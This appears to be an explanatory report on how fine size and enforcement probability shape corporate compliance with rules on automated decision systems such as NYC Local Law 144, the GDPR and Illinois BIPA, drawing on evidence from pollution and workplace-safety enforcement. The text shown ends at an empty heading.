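# Penalty design and enforcement probability in regulating automated decision systems

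## Rules on automated decisions and three ways to punish violations

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or ranking that strongly influences one. Employers use these systems to sort job applicants, lenders use them to accept or refuse borrowers, and landlords use them to screen tenants. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require companies to test, disclose or limit such software, and set penalties for those that don't. A penalty's effect on a company depends on the size of the penalty and on the enforcement probability, meaning the chance that somebody detects a violation, pursues it and secures a punishment. Anyone can look up the size of a fine in the statute, but the enforcement probability is harder to estimate because it depends on what regulators, courts and claimants do.

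A firm that receives 2,000 applications for one job might buy software that scores each résumé and have its recruiters read only the 100 with the highest scores. The software then eliminates 1,900 applicants, even though it doesn't choose who is hired. New York City's rules cover this kind of use. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that an "employment decision" includes screening at any point in the process as well as the final choice.

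The credit example comes from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the company described its method in broad terms, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the lending decisions. The judges ruled that the score was itself a decision, because banks relied on it so heavily that a low score almost always led to refusal. They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't have the information.

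Lawmakers differ on how strongly a score must shape the outcome before the law applies. In New York, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human view, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares two sets of state rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's apply only where no human is meaningfully involved, and a human reviewer counts only if they can interpret the output, actually analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. Colorado's apply whenever the output is a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome. A résumé scorer used by an attentive recruiter could therefore fall outside California's rules but inside Colorado's.

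### What the rules require, and who enforces them

Several duties recur in rules on automated decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires a yearly bias audit, an independent test that compares how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Another common duty is notice, which means telling people that software will assess them. Colorado also requires a plain-language explanation after an unfavorable decision, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

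The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, mainly requires consent. The fourth duty is human review. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a firm that makes a fully automated decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent must let that person contest the result and ask for a human to step in. California has also passed a law on dismissals, as Dent (2026) reported in *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. From July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A human must verify the decision using information from outside the system, according to *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a briefing for employers by the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions.

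Under public enforcement, an agency, a data protection authority or an attorney general acts against firms that ignore these duties. A private right of action lets the affected people sue the firms themselves. A law can provide for both. The choice affects the enforcement probability considerably, because an agency has to work within a budget and weigh other priorities, while a plaintiff's lawyer mainly needs a case that pays.

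### Three laws and their penalties

Three penalty designs cover most cases, and one law serves as an example of each. Only New York City's law specifically regulates decision tools, which limits what a comparison can prove.

New York City uses a fixed fine per violation, whatever the size of the firm. Local Law 144 binds employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT) to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Before using a tool, the employer must make sure it has had a bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The vendor that built the tool is not responsible for the audit. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use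 counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. That would hurt a small recruitment agency but matter little to a large bank. The law gives job applicants no new right to sue, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws.

The GDPR has revenue-based fines, whose ceiling depends on the firm's turnover. It binds almost any organization that handles personal data in the EU, including foreign companies that sell to people there or monitor their behavior. Article 22 bars decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Violations fall in the higher tier of fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.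 National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and people harmed by a violation can also claim compensation in court. In 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million, mainly for suspending drivers' accounts automatically, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

Illinois relies on a private right of action, which lets individuals sue, and on statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that a successful plaintiff can receive without proving the size of the loss. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) binds private companies, but not government agencies or financial institutions already covered by federal privacy rules. Before a company collects a fingerprint, voiceprint, or eye, hand or face scan, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long,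 and get a written release. Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, or for their actual loss if that is larger, plus legal fees. Since August 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as a single violation. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied that limit to pending cases, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Even so, an employer that negligently fingerprinted 10,000 workers without releases could owe $10 million for the collection alone, though the judge may award less because the statutory sums are maximums.

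### Limits of the comparison

The most obvious problem is that the three laws govern different conduct. A company can violate BIPA by scanning people's biometrics without a release, even if no software then makes a decision about them. The Act covers a time clock that reads workers' fingerprints but not a program that ranks typed résumés. It does cover some automated decision systems, since a hiring tool that scanned the geometry of applicants' faces during video interviews would need their releases in Illinois. But its exemption for financial institutions excludes much of the credit market.

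The GDPR has the opposite problem because it covers automated decisions along with nearly every other use of personal data. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the only GDPR fine larger than Uber's was €1.2 billion against Meta for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. The other fines that the European Data Protection Board announced in autumn 2026 included one over Google's handling of location data and one over weak security at the Swedish firm Miljödata. Evidence that such fines made companies tighten their security would be useful, but we couldn't conclude much from it about whether the same companies would give up a profitable scoring model.

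Compliance also costs more in New York than in Illinois. An Illinois employer can often comply by getting a form signed, and the Act expressly lets it make signing a condition of employment. A New York employer must find and pay for an auditor, then publish figures that could expose it to a discrimination claim, which *Null Compliance* identifies as a strong reason to avoid learning the results. If Illinois firms turned out to comply more readily, the lower cost would be part of the explanation. Violations are also easier to notice in Illinois, where a worker knows that she put her finger on a scanner and whether she signed anything first, while a rejected applicant in New York usually has no idea whether software ranked her.

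Each law also combines several features. New York combines small fines with an agency that waits for complaints, while Illinois combines larger sums with plaintiffs' lawyers, an easily proved violation and awards that grow with the number of people affected. Comparing three laws can't separate the effects of that many features, but it can show what firms did under each combination. Sometimes the timing of a change, such as an amendment that cuts damages and leaves the duties alone, gives better evidence about the effect of the penalty itself.

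### How a firm can respond

A firm facing one of these laws can comply, stop using the tool, change how it uses the tool so that the law no longer applies, hide what it is doing, or pay the penalty and carry on. These responses have very different consequences for the people the law is meant to protect, but counts of penalties or published audits tend not to distinguish between them.

Compliance with a rule achieves only as much as the rule requires. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that Local Law 144 does not require any specific action based on the results of a bias audit. An employer can therefore publish a summary showing that its tool favors men, keep using the tool, and comply fully with Local Law 144, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The hope is that publicity will push employers and vendors towards fairer tools and let applicants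 avoid the bad ones. Similarly, in Illinois a signed release makes the collection of biometric data lawful without reducing it.

Dropping an automated tool serves the law's purpose when the tool was harmful and its replacement is better. But a firm that stops using an audited résumé scorer may go back to recruiters skimming applications, and nobody requires employers to audit the recruiters. If the scorer was reasonably fair, applicants may be worse off. The judgment is easier for biometrics, because a company that replaces its fingerprint clock with swipe cards no longer holds the fingerprints the law was meant to protect.

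Rearranging is lawful, or at least arguably so, and is probably the hardest response to judge from outside. Under New York's test, two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties because one gives the score less weight. The résumé firm could instruct its recruiters to treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors. Applicants gain something if the recruiters do so, since a person now considers their case, but if the recruiters keep following the ranking, only the firm's paperwork has changed. California's test for human involvement is meant to rule out such token review. The Court of Justice of the European Union worried about a related move in the SCHUFA case, where dividing the work between a scoring company and a bank could have left neither answerable for the decision.

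An official record may include little about how a company ended its violations. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations but doesn't say how. Uber could have added a human reviewer or abolished the automatic suspensions, for example, and the difference would matter a great deal to drivers.

An employer defeats the law's purpose altogether if it uses a covered tool and posts nothing, or if it commissions an audit, dislikes the results and keeps them private. Such concealment is hard to detect. The 155 student investigators who gathered the data for *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer would have published nothing whether it had never used such a tool, had stopped using one, had changed how it used one or was hiding its use.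 The study's term for this public ignorance is "null compliance."

If a firm pays the penalty and continues the same conduct, the penalty becomes a running cost. Under BIPA, the payment at least gives some compensation to the people whose data the company took, even where it deters nobody. A rejected applicant gets nothing from a fine paid to the city. Whether this option appeals to a firm depends on the cost of complying and on the expected penalty, which is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

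## How a firm weighs compliance against the expected penalty

An employer that skips a bias audit saves the auditor's fee but risks a fine. Economists treat this as an ordinary cost-benefit decision. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) survey the research that followed in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that someone breaks the law if the gain exceeds the enforcement probability multiplied by the fine. The gain can be an avoided cost, such as the price of pollution-control equipment that a factory never buys.

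A hypothetical firm with revenue of $1 billion uses software to rank job applicants. Obeying the rules on such software would cost it $60,000 a year. If it ignores them, it has a 2% chance each year of a $500,000 fine. Its expected penalty is $10,000 a year, so on average it saves $50,000 a year by breaking the law. Over fifty years, it could expect to pay one fine of $500,000 and avoid $3 million in compliance costs.

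A punished firm may also lose customers or job applicants who hear about the case. With this reputational loss included, a firm complies when

C < p × (F + L)

where C is the yearly cost of complying, p is the enforcement probability, F is the fine and L is the reputational loss. Complying and violating cost the same when

p = C ÷ (F + L)

and this value of p is the break-even probability. For the invented firm, leaving reputation aside, it is $60,000 divided by $500,000, or 12%. If a fine would also cost the firm $250,000 in lost business, the break-even probability falls to 8%. Outsiders can calculate this figure without knowing the real enforcement probability. They then only have to judge whether the real one is likely to be higher or lower.

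The enforcement probability is the product of the chances of detection, pursuit and punishment. Suppose somebody notices 20% of violations, the regulator pursues 25% of those, and 40% of its cases end in a fine. The enforcement probability is then 2%. Perfecting only one of these steps would not make the invented firm comply, because its break-even probability is 12%. Perfect detection would raise the enforcement probability to 10%, pursuit of every noticed violation to 8%, and a fine in every case to 5%.

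A firm starts paying lawyers when the regulator opens a case, before it imposes any fine. In this example, the regulator opens a case 5% of the time, so a defense that costs $100,000 adds $5,000 to the yearly expected cost of violating, half as much as the fine adds. An investigation can therefore deter a little even if it ends without a fine.

### One firm under three designs

The $500,000 fine in the example is a high estimate for New York's design, since it is close to what an employer would owe if the city fined it for every day of a year. A firm that expected a few $1,500 fines would have much less reason to comply.

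Suppose the same firm instead faces a revenue-based fine capped at 4% of turnover, as in the GDPR. The cap is $40 million, but the firm has to guess what the regulator would actually impose. If it expects a fine of 0.1% of revenue, or $1 million, and puts the chance of being fined at 0.5% a year, the expected penalty is $5,000 a year, half that of the fixed fine. If it expected the full $40 million at the same probability, the expected penalty would be $200,000 and the firm would comply. Its decision depends on its beliefs about the regulator, and the cap alone is a poor guide.

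Finally, suppose the law gives the people affected a private right of action and statutory damages of $1,000 each. The firm has processed 5,000 people, so it could owe $5 million. If it has a 5% chance of losing a suit, the expected penalty is $250,000, more than four times the cost of complying.

| Design (invented figures) | Amount the firm expects to owe if punished | Enforcement probability | Expected penalty | Break-even probability |
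|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | $500,000 | 2% | $10,000 | 12% |
| Revenue-based fine | $1 million | 0.5% | $5,000 | 6% |
| Private right of action | $5 million | 5% | $250,000 | 1.2% |

The probabilities are made up, so the ranking isn't evidence about the real laws, but changing them shows what produces it. If all three designs had a 2% chance of enforcement, the expected penalties would be $10,000, $20,000 and $100,000, and only the lawsuit would make the firm comply, because the damages grow with the number of people affected. At $1,000 per person and a 5% chance, each additional person adds $50 to the expected penalty, which reaches the compliance cost at 1,200 people. A revenue-based fine of 0.1% of turnover with a 0.5% chance would reach that cost only if the firm had revenue of $12 billion.

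The 5% depends on whether lawyers find the case worth bringing. The example also assumes that the firm would pay promptly and in full, which firms don't always do.

The firm can also stop using the software. Suppose the tool saves it $40,000 a year in recruiters' time. Under the fixed fine, the firm violates, because using the tool unlawfully is worth $30,000 a year after the expected penalty, while using it lawfully would leave the firm $20,000 worse off than having no tool. Under the private right of action, violating would leave it $210,000 worse off than having no tool, so it drops the tool. The larger penalty ends the violation, but no audit takes place. If the tool saved $100,000 a year, the threat of a suit would make the firm comply, because it would still be $40,000 better off than without the tool.

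### How large a fine should be

A lawmaker usually has to set the fine without knowing what each firm would save by violating. Polinsky and Shavell give the standard answer for a fixed enforcement probability: the fine should equal the harm divided by that probability. Suppose that using an unaudited tool does $100,000 of harm to applicants and that p is 2%. The fine should then be $5 million, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. The invented firm would comply, since the $60,000 it would save by violating is less than the expected fine of $100,000.

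By the same logic, the fine should also cover the public money spent on punishing violators. If the chance of detection is 20%, the chance that an investigation ends in a fine is 50%, and the harm is $50,000, then the basic fine is $500,000. A $20,000 investigation adds $40,000, because only half of investigations end in a fine and each fine must therefore cover two of them. Collecting the fine might add another $1,000.

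The formula lets some firms violate the law by design. If the harm were only $30,000, the fine would be $1.5 million, the expected penalty would be $30,000, and a firm with a $60,000 compliance cost would break the law. Under this theory, that is the right outcome because spending $60,000 to prevent $30,000 of harm would be wasteful. Legislators who vote for bias audits probably don't think of them this way. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some economists object to counting a violator's gain as a benefit to society, and that leaving it out would justify stronger and possibly complete deterrence.

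To make every firm comply, a fine based on the violator's gain rather than the harm has to exceed the violator's savings divided by the probability of enforcement. For the invented firm, that means more than $3 million. The gain may be easier to calculate than the harm for automated decisions, because auditors quote prices, while the harm to people eliminated by a biased ranking is hard to estimate.

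The drawback of basing the fine on the firm's savings is that small errors matter more. If the regulator underestimates those savings by 10% and sets the fine at $2.7 million, the expected penalty is $54,000 and the firm violates, however much harm that does. If the regulator instead bases the fine on harm and underestimates a harm of $100,000 by 10%, only firms with compliance costs between $90,000 and $100,000 behave differently. Society loses little when those firms violate, because complying would have cost almost as much as the harm.

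None of the three designs follows either formula. Statutory damages come closest to a harm-based fine because the total rises with the number of people affected, though the sum per person is arbitrary. Turnover may have little to do with harm or gain. For example, a company with $1 billion in revenue might use its scoring tool for fifty vacancies a year, and a much smaller staffing agency might rank a million applicants.

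A regulator must also choose whether to punish harm or the conduct that risks it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of a rupture that would do $10 million of harm. If violations are always detected, a regulator could fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures or $1 million for using it at all. Both fines give the same incentive, but more owners can afford the smaller one. New York's law takes the second approach by fining employers for using an unaudited tool, whether or not the tool discriminates. The city therefore does not have to prove discrimination, but the right fine is hard to calculate because someone must first estimate how likely an unaudited tool is to do harm.

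### Rare, very large fines

Detecting violations costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. A 10% chance of a $100,000 fine, a 1% chance of a $1 million fine and a 0.1% chance of a $10 million fine all have an expected value of $10,000, so they should have the same effect on a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about its average outcome. But the last requires far fewer investigators. Becker concluded that, if offenders were risk-neutral, society would do best to make the probability of punishment arbitrarily close to zero and raise the punishment to match. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

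Polinsky and Shavell note that fines for breaking health and safety rules are often tiny compared with a company's assets, so governments could raise them considerably before reaching any limit. They also calculate that American taxpayers in 1995 paid about two cents on average for each dollar of unpaid tax, including the tax itself, because the authorities audited only 1.7% of individual returns and usually added a penalty of 20% to the unpaid tax. Doubling such a penalty would cost the government little. Extremely high fines, however, cause several problems.

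A firm can't pay more than it owns. Suppose compliance costs a firm $60,000 and the probability of enforcement is 2%. The firm would comply only if the fine exceeded $3 million. If it had just $1 million in assets, its expected loss could never exceed $20,000, whatever fine the statute allowed. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay what it owes. The problem grows as enforcement becomes less likely, because the fine needed to compensate soon exceeds what most small companies are worth.

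Regulators also make mistakes, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model, both clearing a guilty firm and punishing an innocent one weaken deterrence. Suppose a regulator investigates 2% of firms. Among those, it wrongly clears 20% of violators and wrongly fines 10% of compliant firms, and each fine is $500,000. A violator then expects to pay $8,000 and a compliant firm $1,000, so complying saves $7,000 in expected fines instead of $10,000. Raising the fine restores deterrence, but it also raises the expected fines of innocent firms and might bankrupt some of them. Firms may respond by taking excessive precautions or giving up the activity. An employer that isn't sure whether its résumé scorer counts as an AEDT might drop a lawful tool.

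The owner of a small recruitment agency would probably fear a 1% chance of losing $1 million more than a 10% chance of losing $100,000. The rare, large fine therefore deters her more, which supports Becker's case. But some people will violate anyway, and a very large fine makes them bear a risk that benefits nobody. Polinsky and Shavell show that when people are risk-averse, the best fine can be well below the maximum, with more spending on detection. The objection to very large fines is weaker where firms can reliably avoid them by complying, because then only the regulator's mistakes expose anyone to the risk.

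Becker drew on early studies of American crime, which found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means that they like risk, and he concluded that moderate punishments with a real chance of conviction generally work best for such offenders. Firms may behave differently, and studies of regulated industries are a better guide to how they respond.

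Maximum fines for everything would also remove the incentive to stop at a small violation. An employer that posted its audit summary a week late would face the same ruinous fine as one that hid evidence of discrimination, so once it was late, hiding evidence would not increase its fine. Economists call this incentive marginal deterrence, and preserving it requires fines that rise with the harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that fines for minor violations may then be too low to deter them.

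The last problem is that the probability of a penalty depends partly on its size. Becker observed that when punishment is severe, judges and juries may hesitate to convict, and Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may work harder to avoid detection. Suppose a legislature raises the invented firm's fine from $500,000 to $5 million, and judges who used to uphold 40% of cases now uphold 4%. The enforcement probability falls from 2% to 0.2%, so the expected penalty is still $10,000. Courts are unlikely to react this strongly, but any such reaction makes a larger fine less effective.

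### Recent formal models

Several works from 2026 apply this reasoning to data and AI rules. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the compliance rule above to analyze India's data protection law. They suppose complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, and a violation could bring the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion, which makes the break-even probability about 2.9%. They conclude that the fines are already large enough and that compliance will depend on the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

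That conclusion relies on illustrative figures and on a fine at the legal maximum. If both the fine and the reputational loss were a tenth as large, the break-even probability would be 29%, and the size of the penalty would matter a great deal. Their probability also includes the chance that a data breach happens, since a company with poor security may never have one, whereas an employer that uses an unaudited tool in New York has broken the law from the first day.

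A firm's chance of being caught grows with repeated audits. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 security controls, and spots 80% of the faults in those, has a 32% chance of finding any particular fault in one audit. After three yearly audits the chance is almost 69%, assuming that each audit is independent and the company hasn't fixed the fault. One-year figures can therefore understate the risk for a firm that plans to violate indefinitely. Auditors could raise the chance of detection by spotting more of the faults in the controls they check, for example with automated checks, and by aiming audits at the controls most likely to be deficient.

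Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study who should choose the mix of detection and punishment. In their model, a firm such as a lender scores applicants, some of whom may fake their information, and decides how often to check and how severely to punish. Applicants respond only to the product of the two, as in Becker's argument. But checks sometimes flag honest applicants. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations punishes as harshly as allowed and checks as little as possible. A planner who counts that harm punishes less and checks more. If cheating becomes more tempting, the planner should check more and keep the punishment unchanged.

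In the model, applicants know the checking rate and the penalty in advance, and the law caps the penalty. The enforcer is a company policing individuals, so the result applies only loosely to a regulator or plaintiff's lawyer policing companies. Under a law like BIPA, for instance, the legislature sets the damages. The result is still a useful warning that an enforcer who doesn't bear the consequences of mistakes has reason to prefer large penalties to careful detection.

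In the models so far, a firm either complies or doesn't, but many duties can be met to varying degrees. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular people's data from a trained model. In the paper's setup, an operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and an auditor chooses how many tests to run. Higher fines lead to more thorough removal, but each increase achieves less than the one before, because thorough removal damages the trained model and each further step costs the operator more than the last. In the simulations, the improvement is steep at first and levels off once the fine is about twice the cost of a single inspection.

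That threshold shouldn't be taken as a guide to real fines. The simulations use a small program that recognizes handwritten digits, trained on 1,000 images. Lin and colleagues also take the fine as given, treat a single failed test as proof of a violation, and assume that the tests are independent and that the auditor values revenue from fines. For a duty that a firm either meets or doesn't, such as publishing an audit, however, raising the fine changes a firm's behavior only when the fine crosses the break-even point. Across an industry the response could still be gradual, because some firms have much higher compliance costs than others.

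To apply a penalty, a regulator also needs evidence that distinguishes violators from compliant firms. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, examine a regulator that can observe only a system's outputs on a limited set of tests. They prove that incentives can drive out every violator and keep every compliant provider only if a random mixture of violating systems also counts as a violation. For example, a rule might require a score of at least 75 on each of two tests. One system scores 95 and 65, another 65 and 95, so both fail. A provider that sends half of its cases to each would average 80 on both tests and pass, without improving either system. The regulator could rewrite the rule to forbid such mixtures, but it would then exclude some providers that comply honestly.

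## Detection versus size of fine: evidence from other regulated fields

If a firm cares only about the expected penalty, doubling the enforcement probability should have the same effect as doubling the fine. Rules on automated decisions are too new to test that prediction. The best evidence comes from pollution control and workplace safety, where researchers have sometimes chosen at random which firms a regulator watches more closely and then measured how those firms responded.

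### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

In 1996 a court in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

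Working with the board, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random, assigned an auditor to each, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the assigned auditors' readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of these auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

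Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

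The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants that the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses contributed to the effect.

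The plants with reformed audits then polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to 0.11–0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

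The way the board responded to high readings probably explains why. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Plants therefore risked little by reporting honestly unless their pollution was far above the limit.

The reform did not lead more plants to file an audit. A plant that filed nothing risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet each year about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no report. Some had closed or believed they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were the ones not filing. Gujarat therefore had a form of null compliance despite a severe formal penalty.

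### What this means for bias audits

Employers in New York also choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient, whether or not they are in practice. Bias audits leave room for judgment, for example about which records to use and how to treat applicants whose race or sex the employer doesn't know.

The parallel is limited because Gujarat plants wanted favorable reports to escape penalties, while New York employers mainly want to avoid embarrassment or discrimination claims. More honest audits would therefore change employers' behavior only if those risks worry them enough. In Gujarat, honest reports worked because they went to a regulator that had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

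Researchers could also check published bias audits for the pattern seen in Gujarat, where particulate readings clustered just inside the legal limit. American regulators have traditionally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination, so the equivalent would be audit results clustered just above four-fifths. Clustering alone wouldn't prove much, because in Gujarat it might have meant that plants cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, or that officials had set limits most plants could narrowly meet. Only the repeated readings ruled out those explanations, and a second auditor would need the employer's applicant records to repeat a bias audit.

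Such a scheme is affordable in at least some settings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant in total, including some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs and helped pay for this one, reported that the Gujarat board was changing its rules to make audits independent.

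### More inspections with the same penalties

The same researchers tried the more obvious remedy, sending inspectors more often. Of the 960 plants in their sample, 481 received extra inspections and 479 did not. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, each plant in the first group was to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The board could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

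Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported preliminary results to the funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Inspections roughly doubled, from two a year to four, and the board cited more plants for violations. Pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The researchers attributed the small effect to the several steps that still separated an inspection from the threat of a sanction. This fits the theory, in which better detection alone may not be enough to deter violations.

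*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) gives a further explanation for why extra random inspections had little effect: they found fewer extreme violators than the board's own inspections did. When the board chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. In the paper's model, inspections assigned by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio comes from a simulation fitted to the experiment, so it is less secure than the finding that extra random inspections had little effect.

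The estimates aren't precise enough to conclude that honest audits work and extra inspections don't, since the true effect of the audit reform could plausibly also have been as small as 0.1. But both experiments suggest that plants responded where a bad reading was likely to bring a serious penalty.

Random inspections have done better in workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with similar workplaces that it could have picked but didn't. Relative to the second group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. Safety inspectors can require an employer to fit a missing machine guard, so an inspection may prevent injuries even if the fine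 is trivial. An inspector who found an unaudited hiring tool could order an audit, but the benefit to applicants would be much less direct.

Targeting could also matter in workplace safety. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper, used machine learning to estimate which American workplaces would benefit most from an inspection. It concluded that the federal safety agency, OSHA, could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects without spending more. But an agency can target inspections only if it already knows something about the firms. In Gujarat, the board had poor information about pollution, and the 2018 paper concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

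A newer experiment with the same board combined continuous monitoring with a penalty that was hard to avoid. Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, randomly assigned some plants in Surat to a market in emission permits and left the rest under the ordinary limits. Every plant had a device in its chimney that measured particulates continuously. Plants in the market lodged a deposit, from which the board could deduct money if they held too few permits. These plants held enough permits 99% of the time and emitted 20% to 30% less than the other plants, which met their limits only 66% of the time. Trading also made compliance cheaper, so we can't credit the whole difference to the penalty. But the plants outside the market often broke their limits despite having the same devices, which is hard to explain if detection alone is enough.

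### A fine on one mill changes its neighbors

Firms can't observe the probability of enforcement, so they infer it from what happens to them and to other firms. Economists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the firm that receives it, from general deterrence, its effect on other firms. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, measured both among 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills.

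The mills reported their water pollution to regulators every month. Between 1988 and 1996 they committed 423 violations, and regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. The researchers compared violation rates before and after fines, allowing for differences between states, years and mills. An additional fine reduced violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, and the statewide reduction would still have been 64% if the fined mill had responded no more than the others. In the second year the statewide reduction fell to about 27%.

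The size of the fine mattered far less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would cut them by roughly 7% if the relationship held for changes that large. Formal warnings and orders that carried no monetary penalty had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine did.

These results are less secure than those of a randomized experiment. A regulator that starts fining mills may be getting stricter in other ways too, and the mills might have reacted to that. Fines also tend to follow periods with many violations, after which violations might have fallen anyway, although that explains the fined mill's improvement better than its neighbors'. Only about 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction means roughly one or two fewer violators per hundred mills. The results also depend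 on mills reporting honestly, though Shimshack and Ward looked for signs that reports changed when an inspector was present and found none.

The regulators could already see most violations because the mills reported them. A fine changed the mills' belief about whether a reported violation would be penalized. If most violations had been secret, the 24 fines might have had much less effect, since a violator could have assumed that the fined mill was caught by accident.

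Later reviews broadly agree with these findings. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concluded that enforcement deters both the punished firm and others, and that it reduces emissions as well as recorded violations. Alm and Shimshack's *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, which also covers taxes and workplace safety, likewise found important deterrent effects but concluded that deterrence can't explain everything firms do.

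The fine may also be a small part of what enforcement costs a firm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency's actions in the 2011 fiscal year required companies to spend about $19 billion on pollution control and pay $168 million in fines. A neighbor's $48,000 fine could easily frighten a mill into complying if the mill takes it as a sign that the regulator will soon demand new equipment.

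### Publicity as a penalty

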